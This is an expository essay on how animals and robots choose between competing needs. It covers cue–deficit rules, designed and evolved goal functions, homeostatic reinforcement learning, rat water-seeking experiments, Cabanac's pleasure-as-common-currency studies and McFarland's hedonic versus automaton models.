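In *Dynamic Adjustment of the Motivation Degree in an Action Selection Mechanism*, Gershenson and González let simulated animals learn a setting of this kind. Apart from an extra term for drive, their formula adds a floor to the cues and multiplies the sum by the need. The floor rises when the animal has a strong need and perceives nothing that would satisfy it, and falls when the animal perceives the resource but hardly needs it. Two very hungry animals started with a floor of 0.7 for hunger, one in a world without food and the other in a world with plenty. The first searched in vain and its floor rose to the maximum, while the second quickly ate its fill and its floor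 fell to the minimum.

This makes sense for survival because a search is likely to take longer where food is scarce, so the animal needs to start while it is only moderately hungry. If the floor measured trust, one would expect the opposite, because an animal that has found no food has less reason to believe that there is any. The agent that died a minute short of the water also needed to give higher priority to a resource that takes long to reach.

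### A robot that asks for what it lacks most

The simulated robot in Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues (2024), *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training*, has three needs, called thirst, hunger and curiosity, which fall from their ideal levels at different speeds. The robot picks the need with the largest deficit, ignoring cues, and makes one of three babbling sounds, such as "bada". A person then has to work out whether to give it a drink, a cookie or a teddy. The robot learns which sound gets it what it needs, while the person learns what the sounds mean.

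Serving the largest deficit did badly in Spier and McFarland's simulations, but it is sensible here because the person has all three objects to hand. The objects are equally easy to get, and the robot doesn't have to walk between them, so the cue–deficit rule would lead to the same requests.

The two rules would lead to different requests if the person ran out of cookies. A robot following the largest-deficit rule would keep asking for a cookie until another need overtook its hunger. If it also had a cue for what was on the table, it could ask for the drink in the meantime. The experiment didn't include such a shortage, since it was meant to test how well 28 people and the robot learned to understand each other.

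### Can a rule that only reacts allow for what comes later?

Wawerla and Vaughan object that the cue–deficit rule reacts only to the present and therefore fails to cope with the cost of switching between activities. Because the rule involves no planning, they also find it hard to see how it could handle work that loses value with delay.

The objection about switching is too strong. In the invented world, the agent stays at the food until its hunger is only a tenth of its thirst, because the water cue is weak from there. This margin suits a long walk, and the agent makes few journeys. But the size of the margin depends on how the cue fades, which may have little to do with the length of the walk. For example, a charger on the other side of a fence can look close and still be ten minutes' drive away, so a robot that judges its cue by sight could dither.

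The rule can also lead to unnecessary journeys because it considers each resource separately. In a simplified version of Tyrrell's example, an animal has food of value 0.8 to its west, and both food and water, each of value 0.6, to its east. If its hunger and thirst are both 50, the products are 40 for the western food and 30 each for the eastern food and water. Under the cue–deficit rule, the animal goes west and later has to come back to drink. If it added up the products for each place, it would get 60 for the east and go there. Adding can cause problems too, though, as Tyrrell found with the simulated animal that never stopped walking.

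Wawerla and Vaughan's point about delayed work is harder to answer. Suppose a robot's energy deficit is the percentage of its battery that it has used, the charger's cue is 0.2 as seen from the work site, and the cue for work is 1. Even with an empty battery, the product of deficit and cue for refuelling is only 20. If the work deficit stays above 20, the robot keeps working until its battery runs out. That might be right for an urgent rescue, but not for a robot collecting cans in an office.

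A designer could prevent this by multiplying the energy product by a larger constant, or allow it by choosing a smaller one. The rule can therefore produce either of Wawerla and Vaughan's strategies, returning to the charger or working until the battery runs out. But choosing the constant requires comparing future rewards, which a robot that only follows the rule can't do. If its owner becomes more impatient, someone has to adjust the constant.

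Limited foresight is not necessarily better than none. Spier and McFarland's look-ahead rule accounted for distance and for what the agent would lose on the way, but it did poorly without the fallback. The rule predicted only the result of the next meal, which is far short of a full plan, but an agent that has to search for its food rarely knows enough to make one.

### What a cheap rule saves

The usual defence of simple rules in biology is that precision has drawbacks too. Higginson, Fawcett and Houston (2015), in *Evolution of a flexible rule for foraging that copes with environmental variation*, quantified these drawbacks in a simulation of small birds trying to survive the winter. At each step a bird could rest in safety or look for food and risk being eaten. Heavier birds were easier to catch, so large reserves were dangerous as well as useful. The best policy was to forage whenever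 reserves fell below a threshold, which was higher when food was scarcer.

Each bird had 20 genes, and each gene set the threshold for a narrow range of food availability. If a gene was switched off, the bird used the threshold for a neighbouring range. Every active gene raised the bird's metabolism a little. The simulation ran for a million generations, and food availability changed at random from one generation to the next.

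When active genes did not raise metabolism, about 12 stayed active. When a full set of 20 would have raised it by 5%, about four did, mostly those used when food was scarce. When a full set would have raised it by 50%, one or two stayed active, and the birds tried to carry five times the best level of reserves when food was plentiful. In general, the evolved rules were much simpler than the optimal policy but performed almost as well.

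The extra energy that precision required could be fatal. In one comparison, a full set of 20 genes raised metabolism by 10%, and birds found food in only 30% of the steps they spent foraging. About 80% of them died during the winter if all 20 genes used energy, or even if they had only the 12 that evolved when genes used none. The birds' small energy surplus helps to explain these deaths. Each find was worth 4 units, so a foraging bird gained 1.2 units a step on average and used 1, leaving 0.2. Twenty active genes would use half of that surplus, while four would use a tenth.

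These birds had only one resource to manage and knew exactly how much food there was, so the simulation doesn't test the cue–deficit rule directly. But it makes Spier and McFarland's result less surprising. A rule that compares two products can do well in many environments without being exactly optimal in any, and it spares the animal the burden of running a more precise mechanism.

The birds' rules were accurate when food was scarce and mistakes were deadly, and crude when food was plentiful. The plain cue–deficit rule performs worst in the dangerous case, when one deficit is near its limit and the resource is far away. A steeper response to severe deficits would help. If the agent in the invented world cubed each deficit before multiplying it by the cue, a hunger of 40 and a thirst of 88 would give scores of 64,000 for eating and about 68,000 for drinking. The agent would leave for the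 water at once and arrive alive. With a thirst of 50, drinking would score only 12,500, and the agent would still correctly eat first.

But cubing the deficits also makes the agent leave each resource earlier in ordinary times, when its hunger is still almost half its thirst. This raises its average deficit from 12.5 to about 22. Whether that is worth it depends on how often the agent gets dangerously thirsty.

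## Where the goal function comes from: design, evolution and learning

An agent's surroundings and bodily needs determine its true cost function, but the goal function it actually minimizes is built into its nerve cells or program. The agent uses the same goal function everywhere, although whether it should square its deficits or cube them depends on its surroundings. A goal function that fits the cost function well in one place can therefore fit it badly in another.

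The dove that started with a food deficit of 30 and a water deficit of 50 might come from a humid wood where hunger and thirst are equally harmful, and have a goal function that weights them equally. It would then eat for 2.5 minutes and afterward divide its time so that its thirst stays at twice its hunger. If someone moved it to a hot, dry valley where any given level of thirst is four times as harmful, the best policy would be to drink for 35 minutes and then split the time equally between drinking and eating. But the dove would keep following its old policy, because its nerve cells wouldn't have changed.

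In the valley, the dove's old policy has a real cost of 248,250, while the best policy costs 211,667, so the mismatch adds 17%. The old policy still totals 73,250 on the dove's own goal function, the lowest possible total, so the dove has no internal sign that anything is wrong.

If thirst were only twice as harmful in the valley, the old policy's cost would be just 6% above that of the best one. A quadratic cost leaves out death, so these percentages understate the danger to a dove near the lethal boundary. A robot can end up with a mismatch without moving if its owner becomes more impatient.

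### Writing a goal function by hand

McFarland and Bösser's household robot has to divide its time among four jobs: recharging, dishes, floors and windows. According to St Johnston's review in Times Higher Education, their book explains how to combine the separate utilities into one goal function and how to tell whether that function will produce stable behaviour.

With quadratic costs, the simplest combination is a sum:

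C = Kb·b² + Kd·d² + Kf·f² + Kw·w²

Here b is the battery's deficit, and d, f and w are the backlogs of dishes, floors and windows. The K's set how much each one counts relative to the others. If the owner thinks ten dirty plates are as bad as a battery deficit of 40, then Kd must be 16 times Kb, because 16 × 10² equals 40².

Stable behaviour here means that no backlog grows for ever. The test for this uses the share of the robot's time that each job needs, which is the rate at which the job's backlog builds up divided by the rate at which the robot can clear it. If recharging needs 25%, dishes 20%, floors 30% and windows 10%, the sum, S, is 0.85.

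The robot always does the job with the largest product of K, clearing rate and backlog. Call that largest product M. The chosen job lowers C at a rate of 2M, while the growth of all four backlogs raises it by at most 2 × S × M. So C falls at a rate of at least

2 × (1 − S) × M

and this is above zero for as long as S is below 1 and there is anything left to do. If guests double the number of dishes, S rises to 1.05 and no choice of weights can keep every backlog in check. The weights then only determine which job the robot neglects. The calculation also ignores driving from room to room, which has to fit into the spare 15%.

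St Johnston found the goal function complicated and time-consuming even with just these four activities. The sum above is simple because it treats the jobs as independent, but a low battery makes a distant window riskier to clean, and a wet floor gets in the way of the dishes. If every pair of jobs needs its own term, four jobs add six terms and ten jobs add 45. St Johnston expected there to be many jobs, because the robots of the time could manage only very simple skills, and cleaning a house takes a great many of those. McFarland and Bösser accepted that a robot could compare only a few candidate activities at once. They proposed a review procedure to narrow the list, but St Johnston complained that they never explained how it could work.

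He thought sensing was the harder problem, and suggested that the design would be more convincing if the robot could also evaluate the cost of getting lost or of trying to wash paper plates. This suggestion is useful because it brings the robot's own mistakes into the cost function. A robot that often loses its way should assign a higher cost to a trip to a distant room than the distance alone implies.

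St Johnston also objected that no behaviour from a real robot supported the theory. The only real robot in the book appears on its last page, as an example of emergent functionality, meaning useful behaviour that no single part of the program contains. Steels's robots behave in this way when they repeatedly knock against the lamp boxes. St Johnston wondered how a robot could assess the consequences of such behaviour, and it is hard to see how a designer could give a utility to an activity that isn't on the list. McFarland and Spier's later robots provided some of the missing evidence, but they chose between two activities rather than four.

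### Evolving a goal function

A designer who sets utilities by hand has to work out how useful each behaviour is in every relevant situation. *Utility and rational decision-making* calls this unmanageable for more than a few behaviours. Wahde developed a method that uses simulated evolution to set the utilities instead. Sandholt investigated the method under Wahde's supervision in *A Study of the Generation and Organization of Behaviors for Autonomous Robots* (2004).

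Each behaviour gets its own utility function, usually a polynomial in the robot's state variables. These include sensor readings and internal variables that play the part of hormone levels. With an energy deficit e and a sensor reading p, a second-degree polynomial is

U = a0 + a1·e + a2·p + a3·e² + a4·e·p + a5·p²

The robot performs whichever behaviour currently has the highest U. If a4 is the only nonzero coefficient and p is the cue for the resource, this selection rule is the cue–deficit rule. A designer using the method doesn't have to know in advance whether the cue–deficit rule, a sum or something in between will work best.

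An evolutionary algorithm finds the coefficients. It starts with many random sets, runs a robot with each one and scores the results. It then copies the best sets with small random changes and repeats the process for many generations.

Sandholt distinguishes the task behaviour, which is what the robot is for, from auxiliary behaviours such as charging. Suppose the score counts only the task. Let the utility of working be fixed at 1 and the utility of charging be a × e², where e is the percentage of the battery that the robot has used. If a is 0.0001, the utility of charging doesn't reach that of working until the battery is flat, so the robot works only one shift and scores badly. If a is 0.0004, the robot goes to charge when it has used 50% of the battery, and can work again later. Selection therefore gives charging a value even though the score doesn't count it, much as Toda's fungus was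 worth having only because it helped the robot collect ore.

A robot with only this function would leave the charger as soon as its deficit dropped below 50%. A slowly fading variable, like the hormones Bryson describes, could keep it charging past that point, which is a good reason to include such variables in the polynomial.

Sandholt studied the method with four behaviours and reports that the evolved systems for choosing between them gave promising results. The method was also robust to different implementations of the behaviours.

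Evolution can also produce a mismatch. Robots usually evolve in a simulator, and Sandholt calls the difference between their behaviour there and in the world the reality gap. If simulated batteries last longer than real ones, selection will favour robots that leave for the charger too late. Engineers can improve the simulator, make the robot more tolerant of noise or let it adapt after it leaves the simulator. They can also evolve the program on the physical robot, which removes the gap but requires running every bad set of coefficients on real hardware.

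Many possible sets of valuations may be bad. In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment in which Damoulas and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to evolve how agents value the effects of their actions on their bodies. Only a small fraction of the agents kept their physiology stable, and those agents passed their valuations to the next generation.

### Learning from a falling drive

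Evolution needs generations to correct a goal function, so it can't help a dove that has just arrived in a dry valley. An animal that learns can adjust within its own life, if it has a way to tell good results from bad ones. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring reward, but researchers usually take the reward as given. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) derive the reward from the body's needs.

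They start with the distance between the body's present state H and its ideal state H*, and call this distance the drive:

D(H) = (Σ |h*i − hi|^n)^(1/m)

The sum runs over all the regulated variables, such as glucose and temperature, and m and n are constants. If an outcome changes the body's state by K, its reward is the drop in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The table gives some rewards for an animal with deficits of food and water, when m is 2 and n is 4.

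| Food and water deficits | What the animal gets | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 10 units of water | 100 |
| 0 and 40 | 10 units of water | 700 |
| 0 and 40 | 20 units of water | 1,200 |
| 30 and 40 | 10 units of water | 563 |
| 30 and 40 | 10 units of food | 187 |

The same drink is worth seven times as much to the thirstier animal, and a bigger drink is worth more than a small one. Hunger makes the drink less rewarding, even though the drink does nothing about hunger. Keramati and Gutkin want their formula to reproduce all of these effects, and they get them by making n greater than m and m greater than 1. The quadratic cost used for the dove corresponds to m = 1 and n = 2, just outside that range. It gives the first two effects but not the third, because it adds hunger and thirst separately. (Keramati and Gutkin write that m = n = 1 gives ordinary Euclidean distance, but that requires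 m = n = 2.)

If a fall in drive counts as reward and a rise as punishment, an animal that simply added up its rewards would be indifferent between staying safe and coming close to death before recovering. Suppose its drive is 50. It could bring this down to 20 at once and stay there, or let it climb to a near-fatal 90 and then bring it down to 20. The rewards add up to 30 in both cases, because the punishment on the way up cancels the extra reward on the way down.

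Discounting removes this indifference. If a reward one step later counts for only 0.9 as much, the direct route is still worth 30, but the detour is worth −40 + 0.9 × 70, or 23. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result. If γ is the discount factor and the process goes on indefinitely, integration by parts gives

total discounted reward = D(H0) − ln(1/γ) × total discounted drive

where H0 is the starting state. The animal can't change the first term, so when γ is below 1, the behaviour that collects the most reward is also the behaviour that keeps the discounted drive lowest.

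Keramati and Gutkin's claim that this explains why animals discount the future at all seems too strong, because the need for discounting comes from defining reward as a change in drive. The dove's quadratic cost builds up for every minute it spends hungry or thirsty, so detours add to the total even without discounting. The proof does show that an animal with ordinary reward-learning machinery can regulate its body well, provided its rewards track its needs and it discounts future rewards.

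The animal learns what each action is worth in each situation, including its internal situation. The goal function's regulated variables, their ideal levels, the exponents and the discount factor are set before learning begins, presumably by evolution in an animal, and by the designer in a robot. Even an animal that learned efficiently would learn to drink too little if its inborn ideal level for water were too low for the dry valley.

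Learning helps most when the drive is right but the world has changed. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days because the cue began to trigger a warming response in advance. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the ethanol, and the animals became too warm. The learned response no longer suited the conditions, but it weakened within four such sessions. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, agents that could either warm themselves at the cue or do nothing learned to warm themselves, because this reduced the total deviation.

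An animal also has to estimate, before food or water reaches its bloodstream, how much the outcome will reduce its drive. Keramati and Gutkin propose that it bases this estimate on taste and texture. Very tasty food can then seem to meet more of a need than it does, which would explain some overeating.

Several groups have put rewards of this kind into simulated robots. In Cos and colleagues' study, an agent whose rewards depended on its internal state learned faster and settled into more stable behaviour. In *Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots*, Berto, Costa and colleagues (2023) added a fixed bonus for each charging spot, regardless of how much energy the robot needed. The bonus most influenced robots that used energy slowly, and the robots ignored it when survival was at risk. A badly chosen bonus might therefore go unnoticed in a harsh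 environment but affect behaviour in an easy one.

Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, built a related mechanism into simulated agents that search for a hidden target. The researchers themselves chose the reward's cost term, which grows as an agent's battery and mission time run down, so wasteful movements count for more late in the mission. They keep this term bounded and add it to the reward, rather than multiplying the reward by the agent's urgency, so that a nearly empty battery doesn't destabilize learning. The complete system learned faster and navigated more safely than standard reinforcement learning, but it also had modules for planning and for learning from radio cues, and Shan and colleagues attribute the safer exploration to the cues.

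### Working backwards from behaviour

Biologists have to infer an animal's goal function from its behavior because they can't observe its exponents or ideal levels directly. Reinagel (2021), in *Rational regulation of water-seeking effort in rodents*, tried this with rats that had to work for all their water. A rat entered a chamber, watched a noisy pattern of moving dots and licked on the left or right to report the direction of motion. A correct answer earned a drop of water, and a wrong one led to a two-second timeout. The rats were right about 75% of the time.

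Reinagel kept the size of the drop constant for up to two weeks and then changed it. Four rats had access to the task around the clock. All four did more trials a day when the drops were smaller, but they still drank more water when the drops were larger, so they weren't aiming for a fixed amount.

To account for both results, Reinagel proposed this utility for a day with L trials and an expected reward of w millilitres per trial:

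U = (α + 1) × ln(wL + 1) − wL − βL

The first two terms are the value of the water, which is greatest when the rat has drunk α millilitres. The last term is the cost of the work, and β is the cost of one trial. Setting the slope to zero gives the best daily intake:

H = (α + 1) × w / (w + β) − 1

If work had no drawback for the rat, β would be zero and the rat would always drink α. The table shows the predictions for α = 25 and β = 0.01, Reinagel's illustrative values.

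| Expected water per trial | Trials a day | Water a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 ml | 1,200 | 12.0 ml |
| 0.02 ml | 817 | 16.3 ml |
| 0.04 ml | 495 | 19.8 ml |
| 0.10 ml | 226 | 22.6 ml |

Like the dove, the rat doesn't have to work out the day's total. It can do another trial if one more is worth the effort. Reinagel checked this against the timing of trials in two-hour sessions. For two of the rats, the calculated value of one more trial fell to half its starting level after 39 trials for one and 22 for the other, when each had drunk only about 0.9 ml. The rats did slow down sharply early in the session, long before they had made up for 22 hours without water.

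Reinagel cautions that these data don't test the theory, because she chose the equations to fit them. For four rats studied on both the two-hour and the 24-hour schedule, she compared the utility model with one that assumes a fixed intake for each schedule. The utility model fit two of the rats much better, and the two models fit the other two about equally well.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't identify the function uniquely. As with the dove's tendencies to eat and drink, rescaling every utility in the same way changes no choices, so we can't tell from the number of trials how much better one option is than another. Choices between gambles narrow the range of possible functions, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory implies, but the zero point and the unit remain arbitrary.

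A deeper ambiguity comes from the split between water and work. In Reinagel's equation every trial is equally tiring, and the rat stops because water loses its appeal. Suppose instead that L trials cost c × L², so the thousandth trial is twice as tiring as the five-hundredth. Let the value of one more millilitre, after the rat has drunk H, be

2c × H × (α − H)² / (β² × (H + 1)²)

This rat differs from the first one but does exactly the same number of trials at every reward size. Many other effort curves can also be paired with a water curve that gives the same number of trials. Because the experiment varied only the reward, it can show how the effort and water curves balance but not the shape of each one.

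An experimenter can tell the two rats apart by giving them some free water. If each gets 5 ml a day when the expected reward is 0.02 ml per trial, the first rat cuts its work to 567 trials and drinks the same total as before. The second finds the shorter day less tiring, so it does about 614 trials and drinks more than before. Reinagel proposed free water as a test of her equation. She also suggested measuring α directly, by letting the rat drink as much as it likes, so that only β would have to be fitted.

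A function that fits one environment may fail in another. In an earlier study that Reinagel discusses, the reward changed many times within a two-hour session, and mice worked harder when it was larger. In her own experiment the changes lasted for days, and rats worked harder when the reward was smaller. Both patterns make sense, since an animal can wait a few minutes for a larger reward but can't wait two weeks. The animals were therefore sensitive to how long a reward size was likely to last, which neither α nor β represents.

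Choices don't reveal the cost function either. In Reinagel's earlier work, *Training Rats Using Water Rewards Without Water Restriction* (2018), rats needed 12 to 13 ml of water a day to stay healthy but drank 20 to 24 ml when it was free. In the later experiment, rats that stayed healthy on 8 to 10 ml when drops were small worked for up to three times as much when drops were large. They can't store the surplus and soon pass it as urine, so much of this work would be wasted if dehydration were the only harm to avoid. Reinagel suspects that the extra water lets them eat more dry food, which they can store. Measuring how much they eat would test this. If she is right, working for the extra water could be close to the best policy for food and water together.

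## Pleasure as the common currency, and McFarland's alternative

Reinagel could not ask her rats whether they stopped working because water lost its appeal or because the work became more tiring. Michel Cabanac, a physiologist at Laval University in Quebec, used people's descriptions of what they felt to look for the quantity that governs trade-offs. He concluded that people and animals maximize the pleasure they feel.

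Cabanac (1991) took the problem from McFarland and Sibly, who had argued that all motivations meet in a behavioural final common path, where the brain must weigh them against each other. He complained that ethologists' models of optimal behaviour leave out how the animal decides, since a cost function determines when a dove should leave its grain but doesn't describe what makes it leave. According to Cabanac, eating, drinking, warmth and rest each bring some amount of pleasure or displeasure, and the animal does whatever brings the most net pleasure. Pleasure would then be a common currency that the animal experiences.

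### How pleasure could keep track of needs

Maximizing pleasure serves an animal well only if pleasant things are usually good for it. Cabanac's evidence that they are is alliesthesia, his name for the way the same stimulus feels pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body. People whose bodies are too cold report that moderate warmth on the skin is pleasant and cold is unpleasant, and overheated people report the opposite. Once their temperature returns to normal, neither stimulus feels strongly pleasant or unpleasant. Similarly, a flavour that hungry people enjoy can become indifferent or unpleasant when they are full.

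Pleasure of this kind depends on deficits and cues much as tendencies do in McFarland's models. Under the quadratic cost function, the dove should eat when K1·r1·x1 is greater than K2·r2·x2. If the pleasure of eating were proportional to the first product and the pleasure of drinking to the second, a dove that always did the more pleasant thing would follow the optimal switching line exactly. Cabanac's theory is therefore compatible with the mathematics of cost functions, and adds the claim that the dove experiences the quantities it compares as pleasure.

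Many actions bring both pleasure and displeasure, and Cabanac assumes that the two add up. Suppose one effect of an action raises an animal's pleasure from a to A, while another effect lowers it from B to b. The animal should act if

A + b > a + B

In a hypothetical case, a treat raises a rat's pleasure in taste from 0 to 8, but fetching it through the cold lowers the rat's pleasure in warmth from 2 to −4. Total pleasure rises from 2 to 4, so the rat gets the treat. If the treat raised its pleasure in taste only to 5, the total would fall to 1 and the rat would stay put.

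### Cold, steep slopes and a video game

Cabanac tested the theory on people by measuring their pleasure and their choices in separate sessions. First, they rated the pleasantness of each of two sensations under every combination of two conditions. Adding the two ratings gave a map of how pleasant each combination was. In later sessions, the experimenter fixed one condition and let the person adjust the other. The theory predicts that people's choices will fall in the pleasant parts of their own maps.

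In one experiment, Cabanac and LeBlanc studied the conflict between cold and fatigue. The subjects wore swimsuits and tennis shoes and walked on a treadmill at 3 km/h in a climate chamber. They rated 25 combinations of slope, from level to 24%, and temperature, from 25°C down to 5°C. When later made to walk at 10°C, one subject asked for a slope of 23.5%. With the treadmill level, the same subject asked for 26°C. Both choices lay in the pleasant part of the map of that person's ratings.

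The choices also helped to replace the heat people lost, because they generally worked harder the colder it was. A 70 kg person walking up a 23.5% slope at that speed does about 130 watts of work against gravity. Cabanac estimates that walking produces about three times as much heat as external work, so climbing the slope produced almost 400 watts of heat.

A second treadmill experiment tested more directly whether people add their sensations together. Subjects rated the discomfort in their legs and in their chests separately, at different slopes and speeds. They then climbed 300 metres, choosing the slope when the experimenter fixed the speed, or the speed when the experimenter fixed the slope. In the results Cabanac plots for one subject, the choices followed the sum of the two discomforts more closely than either one alone. That subject took about 40 minutes to finish the climb in each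 of eight sessions, whatever the slope or speed.

Cabanac then tested how people trade off cold against an activity with no obvious use to the body. Twelve people played a video game for an hour, rating their enjoyment every five minutes. In another session they sat in the climate chamber while it cooled from 25°C to 7°C over an hour, and rated how the temperature felt. In a third session they played the game as the chamber cooled, and could leave whenever they wanted. Using the ratings from the other two sessions, Cabanac predicted that each person would leave when the displeasure of the cold equalled the pleasure of the game.

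The predictions were good, with a correlation of 0.977 between predicted and actual stays. The line that best fitted the results was

actual stay = 0.993 × predicted stay + 5.29 minutes

so people stayed about five minutes longer than predicted. The high correlation owes something to how much the predictions differed, since they ranged from 5 minutes to over an hour. An extra five or six minutes hardly matters for someone who stays an hour, but the person with the shortest predicted stay remained in the chamber about twice as long as predicted.

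The result is still impressive, because it depends on people using the same scale for two unlike sensations. If they had rated cold in units twice as large as those for the game, the predicted times would have been wrong. The experimenters gave them no reference points for either scale and told them only to use positive numbers for pleasure and negative ones for displeasure. Heart rate, blood pressure, and core and skin temperatures did not track the discomfort ratings in a way that could predict when people would leave.

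Cabanac explained the extra minutes by saying that people have no reason to leave when pleasure and displeasure are equal, so they stay until the cold gets worse. The game may also have made the cold feel less unpleasant. *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception* reports an experiment in which volunteers could either accept a reward along with a painful electric stimulus or refuse both. When the choice involved a strong conflict, those who accepted felt the stimulus as less intense, and those who refused felt it as more intense. If playing a game similarly reduces the discomfort of cold, ratings from a session without a game would overstate the players' discomfort, and Cabanac's predicted leaving times would be too early, as they were.

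### Discomfort for pay and tasty sandwiches

Cabanac (1986), in *Money versus pain*, paid ten men to sit against a wall with no seat under them, which soon makes the thighs hurt. In five of six sessions, each man earned a fixed amount for every 20 seconds, set at a different rate each session, from 0.2 to 7.8125 French francs. In the other session he got a lump sum. The men began to report pain after 15 seconds on average, and their ratings rose steadily from there. Their endurance increased only with the logarithm of the pay rate. Each rate was 2.5 times the one below it, so each increase in pay added about the same number of seconds.

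Another experiment, with cold instead of thigh pain, gave the same logarithmic pattern. Cabanac assumed that people stopped when their displeasure exceeded the pleasure of the money they expected. But in these experiments he reports ratings only for pain and cold, so he inferred the pleasure of being paid from when people stopped. The pay experiments are therefore weaker support for his theory than the video game experiment, in which people rated both sides of the trade-off.

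A study from Cabanac's department reversed the arrangement and made people pay for pleasure. According to HealthDay's *Tasty Food is Preferred, But Only if it Costs Less*, the subjects rated ten types of sandwich for taste. When lunch was free, they took the tastiest sandwiches first. On a second visit, the sandwiches had prices, with the best-tasting ones the most expensive, and the subjects' choices reflected a desire to save money. Under Cabanac's theory, the displeasure of paying more outweighed the extra pleasure of the better sandwich.

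### Rats and iguanas that left the warmth

Animals can't rate their pleasure, but Cabanac thought they made the same kind of trade-off. He and K. G. Johnson trained rats to feed for two hours a day in a warm shelter. Once a week the rats could also get very tasty food 16 metres away, in moving air at −15°C. They didn't need it, because they had ordinary food in the shelter, but they ran out for short meals, hurried back, and ate up to half of that day's food in the cold. Some got frostbite on their ears or tails. When the food outside was less tasty, they made only one or two trips and stayed for less time.

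Balasko and Cabanac (1998), in *Behavior of juvenile lizards (Iguana iguana) in a conflict between temperature regulation and palatable food*, gave young green iguanas a similar choice between staying in a warm refuge with standard food and going into the cold to reach lettuce. In the first experiment, the time between sessions with lettuce varied from one to eight days, but this did not change how long the iguanas stayed at the lettuce. Balasko and Cabanac concluded that the iguanas did not build up a need for lettuce while they went without it. In the second experiment, the colder it was near the lettuce, the less often the iguanas visited and the less time they spent eating it.

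Balasko and Cabanac took this as support for a common currency that lets lizards compare taste with temperature. The first experiment is evidence against the idea that the iguana was simply reducing a growing lettuce deficit, because it should then have stayed longer after eight days than after one. But the lettuce could have had a constant value in the iguana's goal function without the iguana enjoying it. The experiments show that taste and cold affected the same decision, but they don't show whether the iguana felt either of them.

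### McFarland's hedonic and automaton models

In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* (2008), McFarland compared two accounts of what happens inside an animal that makes such a choice. The philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes the main passages in his 2009 review of the book. In the hedonic model, feelings from various parts of the body combine in some way, and the animal adjusts its behaviour to get the most pleasure and the least displeasure. In the automaton model, the animal's body and behaviour adjust automatically, because natural selection or a designer has tuned the machinery to best balance rival needs. McFarland thought the fundamental difference was that the maximized quantity is explicit in the hedonic model and implicit in the automaton model.

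He counted information as explicit only if a physical token carries it, as a written number does, and something, "most likely someone", uses that information. A rule that merely works as if it contained the information doesn't qualify. The dove that eats because 60 is greater than 50 keeps its total cost low, but this total is implicit because no token in the dove stands for it.

Cabanac's wall-sitting men show how hard it is to distinguish the two models by behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man's pain starts after 15 seconds and rises by one unit every 10 seconds. In the hedonic model, the prospect of pay gives him 4 units of pleasure at the lowest rate and 2 more for each step up in pay. He stays until his pain equals this pleasure. In the automaton model, a nerve signal from his thighs grows as fast as pain does in the hedonic model, and a second signal, set by the rate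 of pay, keeps him in position. He gives up when the first signal exceeds the second.

| Pay per 20 seconds, in francs | Pleasure of the pay, or strength of the signal to stay | Time until he gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 55 seconds |
| 0.5 | 6 | 75 seconds |
| 1.25 | 8 | 95 seconds |
| 3.125 | 10 | 115 seconds |
| 7.8125 | 12 | 135 seconds |

Both models produce the same times, including the logarithmic pattern Cabanac found, in which each 2.5-fold rise in pay adds 20 seconds. The logarithm could describe how each extra amount of money pleases people less, or how a nerve signal levels off. More precise timing wouldn't show which model is right, because each can match any time the other predicts, using the same numbers.

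The men's reports of pain don't distinguish between the models either. If the signal from a man's thighs affects both his pain ratings and when he stands up, the two will correlate even if the feeling has no influence on his behaviour. To tell the models apart, an experimenter would need to find people who make the trade-off without the feeling, or who have the feeling but act as if they didn't.

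### Motives that people cannot report

McFarland wasn't convinced that trade-offs with money "necessarily involve a conscious mental component". Such trade-offs seem to support the hedonic model, since a banknote satisfies no bodily need and people presumably must think about what it is worth to them before they put up with pain for it. But McFarland argued that a subliminal process, one below the level of awareness, can apparently take the place of a conscious motive.

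*How the brain translates money into force* (2007), a brain-imaging study published the year before his book, suggests how this could work. People saw a picture of a pound or a penny coin, then squeezed a hand grip. The harder they squeezed, the higher the fluid rose in an on-screen thermometer and the more of the coin's value they won. The researchers varied how long the coin appeared. At the longest of three durations, people reliably saw which coin it was. They squeezed harder for a pound even when they couldn't report how much was at stake, and a region in the base of the forebrain was involved in this effect.

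Squeezing takes effort, so these people were trading effort for money, and the amount affected the trade even when they couldn't report it. This is close to the evidence McFarland needed. However, psychologists have since become more critical of research on unconscious influences, mainly because it is difficult to show that someone was unaware of something. A person who glimpsed a pound coin but isn't sure may say they saw nothing. If this happened in even some trials, it could make the average grip stronger for pounds than for pennies. The finding makes McFarland's objection plausible, but it is not secure enough to settle whether people can weigh money against effort without any awareness of the money.

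It also concerns awareness of the amount rather than of a feeling. The researchers measured how well people's skin conducted electricity, which increases with bodily arousal, and treated this as a sign of an emotional response to the money. Someone might feel slightly excited without knowing that a pound coin was the cause. Cabanac could then say that the excitement made them squeeze harder, and that his theory never required them to know what caused it.

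### Receiving an experience and knowing it

McFarland's test for subjective experience is that the agent "is the recipient of experience, and knows it". A flicker of excitement that someone feels but doesn't notice would fail it. Dennett illustrates how demanding the test is with sleepers who turn over into a less painful position. They may well have been in pain, but turning over doesn't show that they knew it. For the same reason, even a fish that struggles hard on a hook gives no clear evidence of subjective experience.

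The wall-sitting men pass this test easily if we take their word for it, because someone who rates his own pain knows that he has it. Cabanac's rats rubbed their ears in the cold, but this doesn't show that they knew they were cold, and the iguanas' shorter visits show it even less. According to Dennett, McFarland repeatedly concluded that we don't yet have the evidence to say whether animals have subjective experience, even in the case of his own dog, Border. In the passage about her that Oxford University Press reprinted, McFarland adds that we can't rely on language with a dog the way we can with children.

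The definition makes this conclusion easier to reach. A baby with colic may be in pain without having any idea that it is the one in pain, and most people would still say that it has an experience. If we drop the words "and knows it", McFarland's evidence only has to show that Border has feelings, not that she knows anything about them. Her choices still don't show this, because both models account for those choices.

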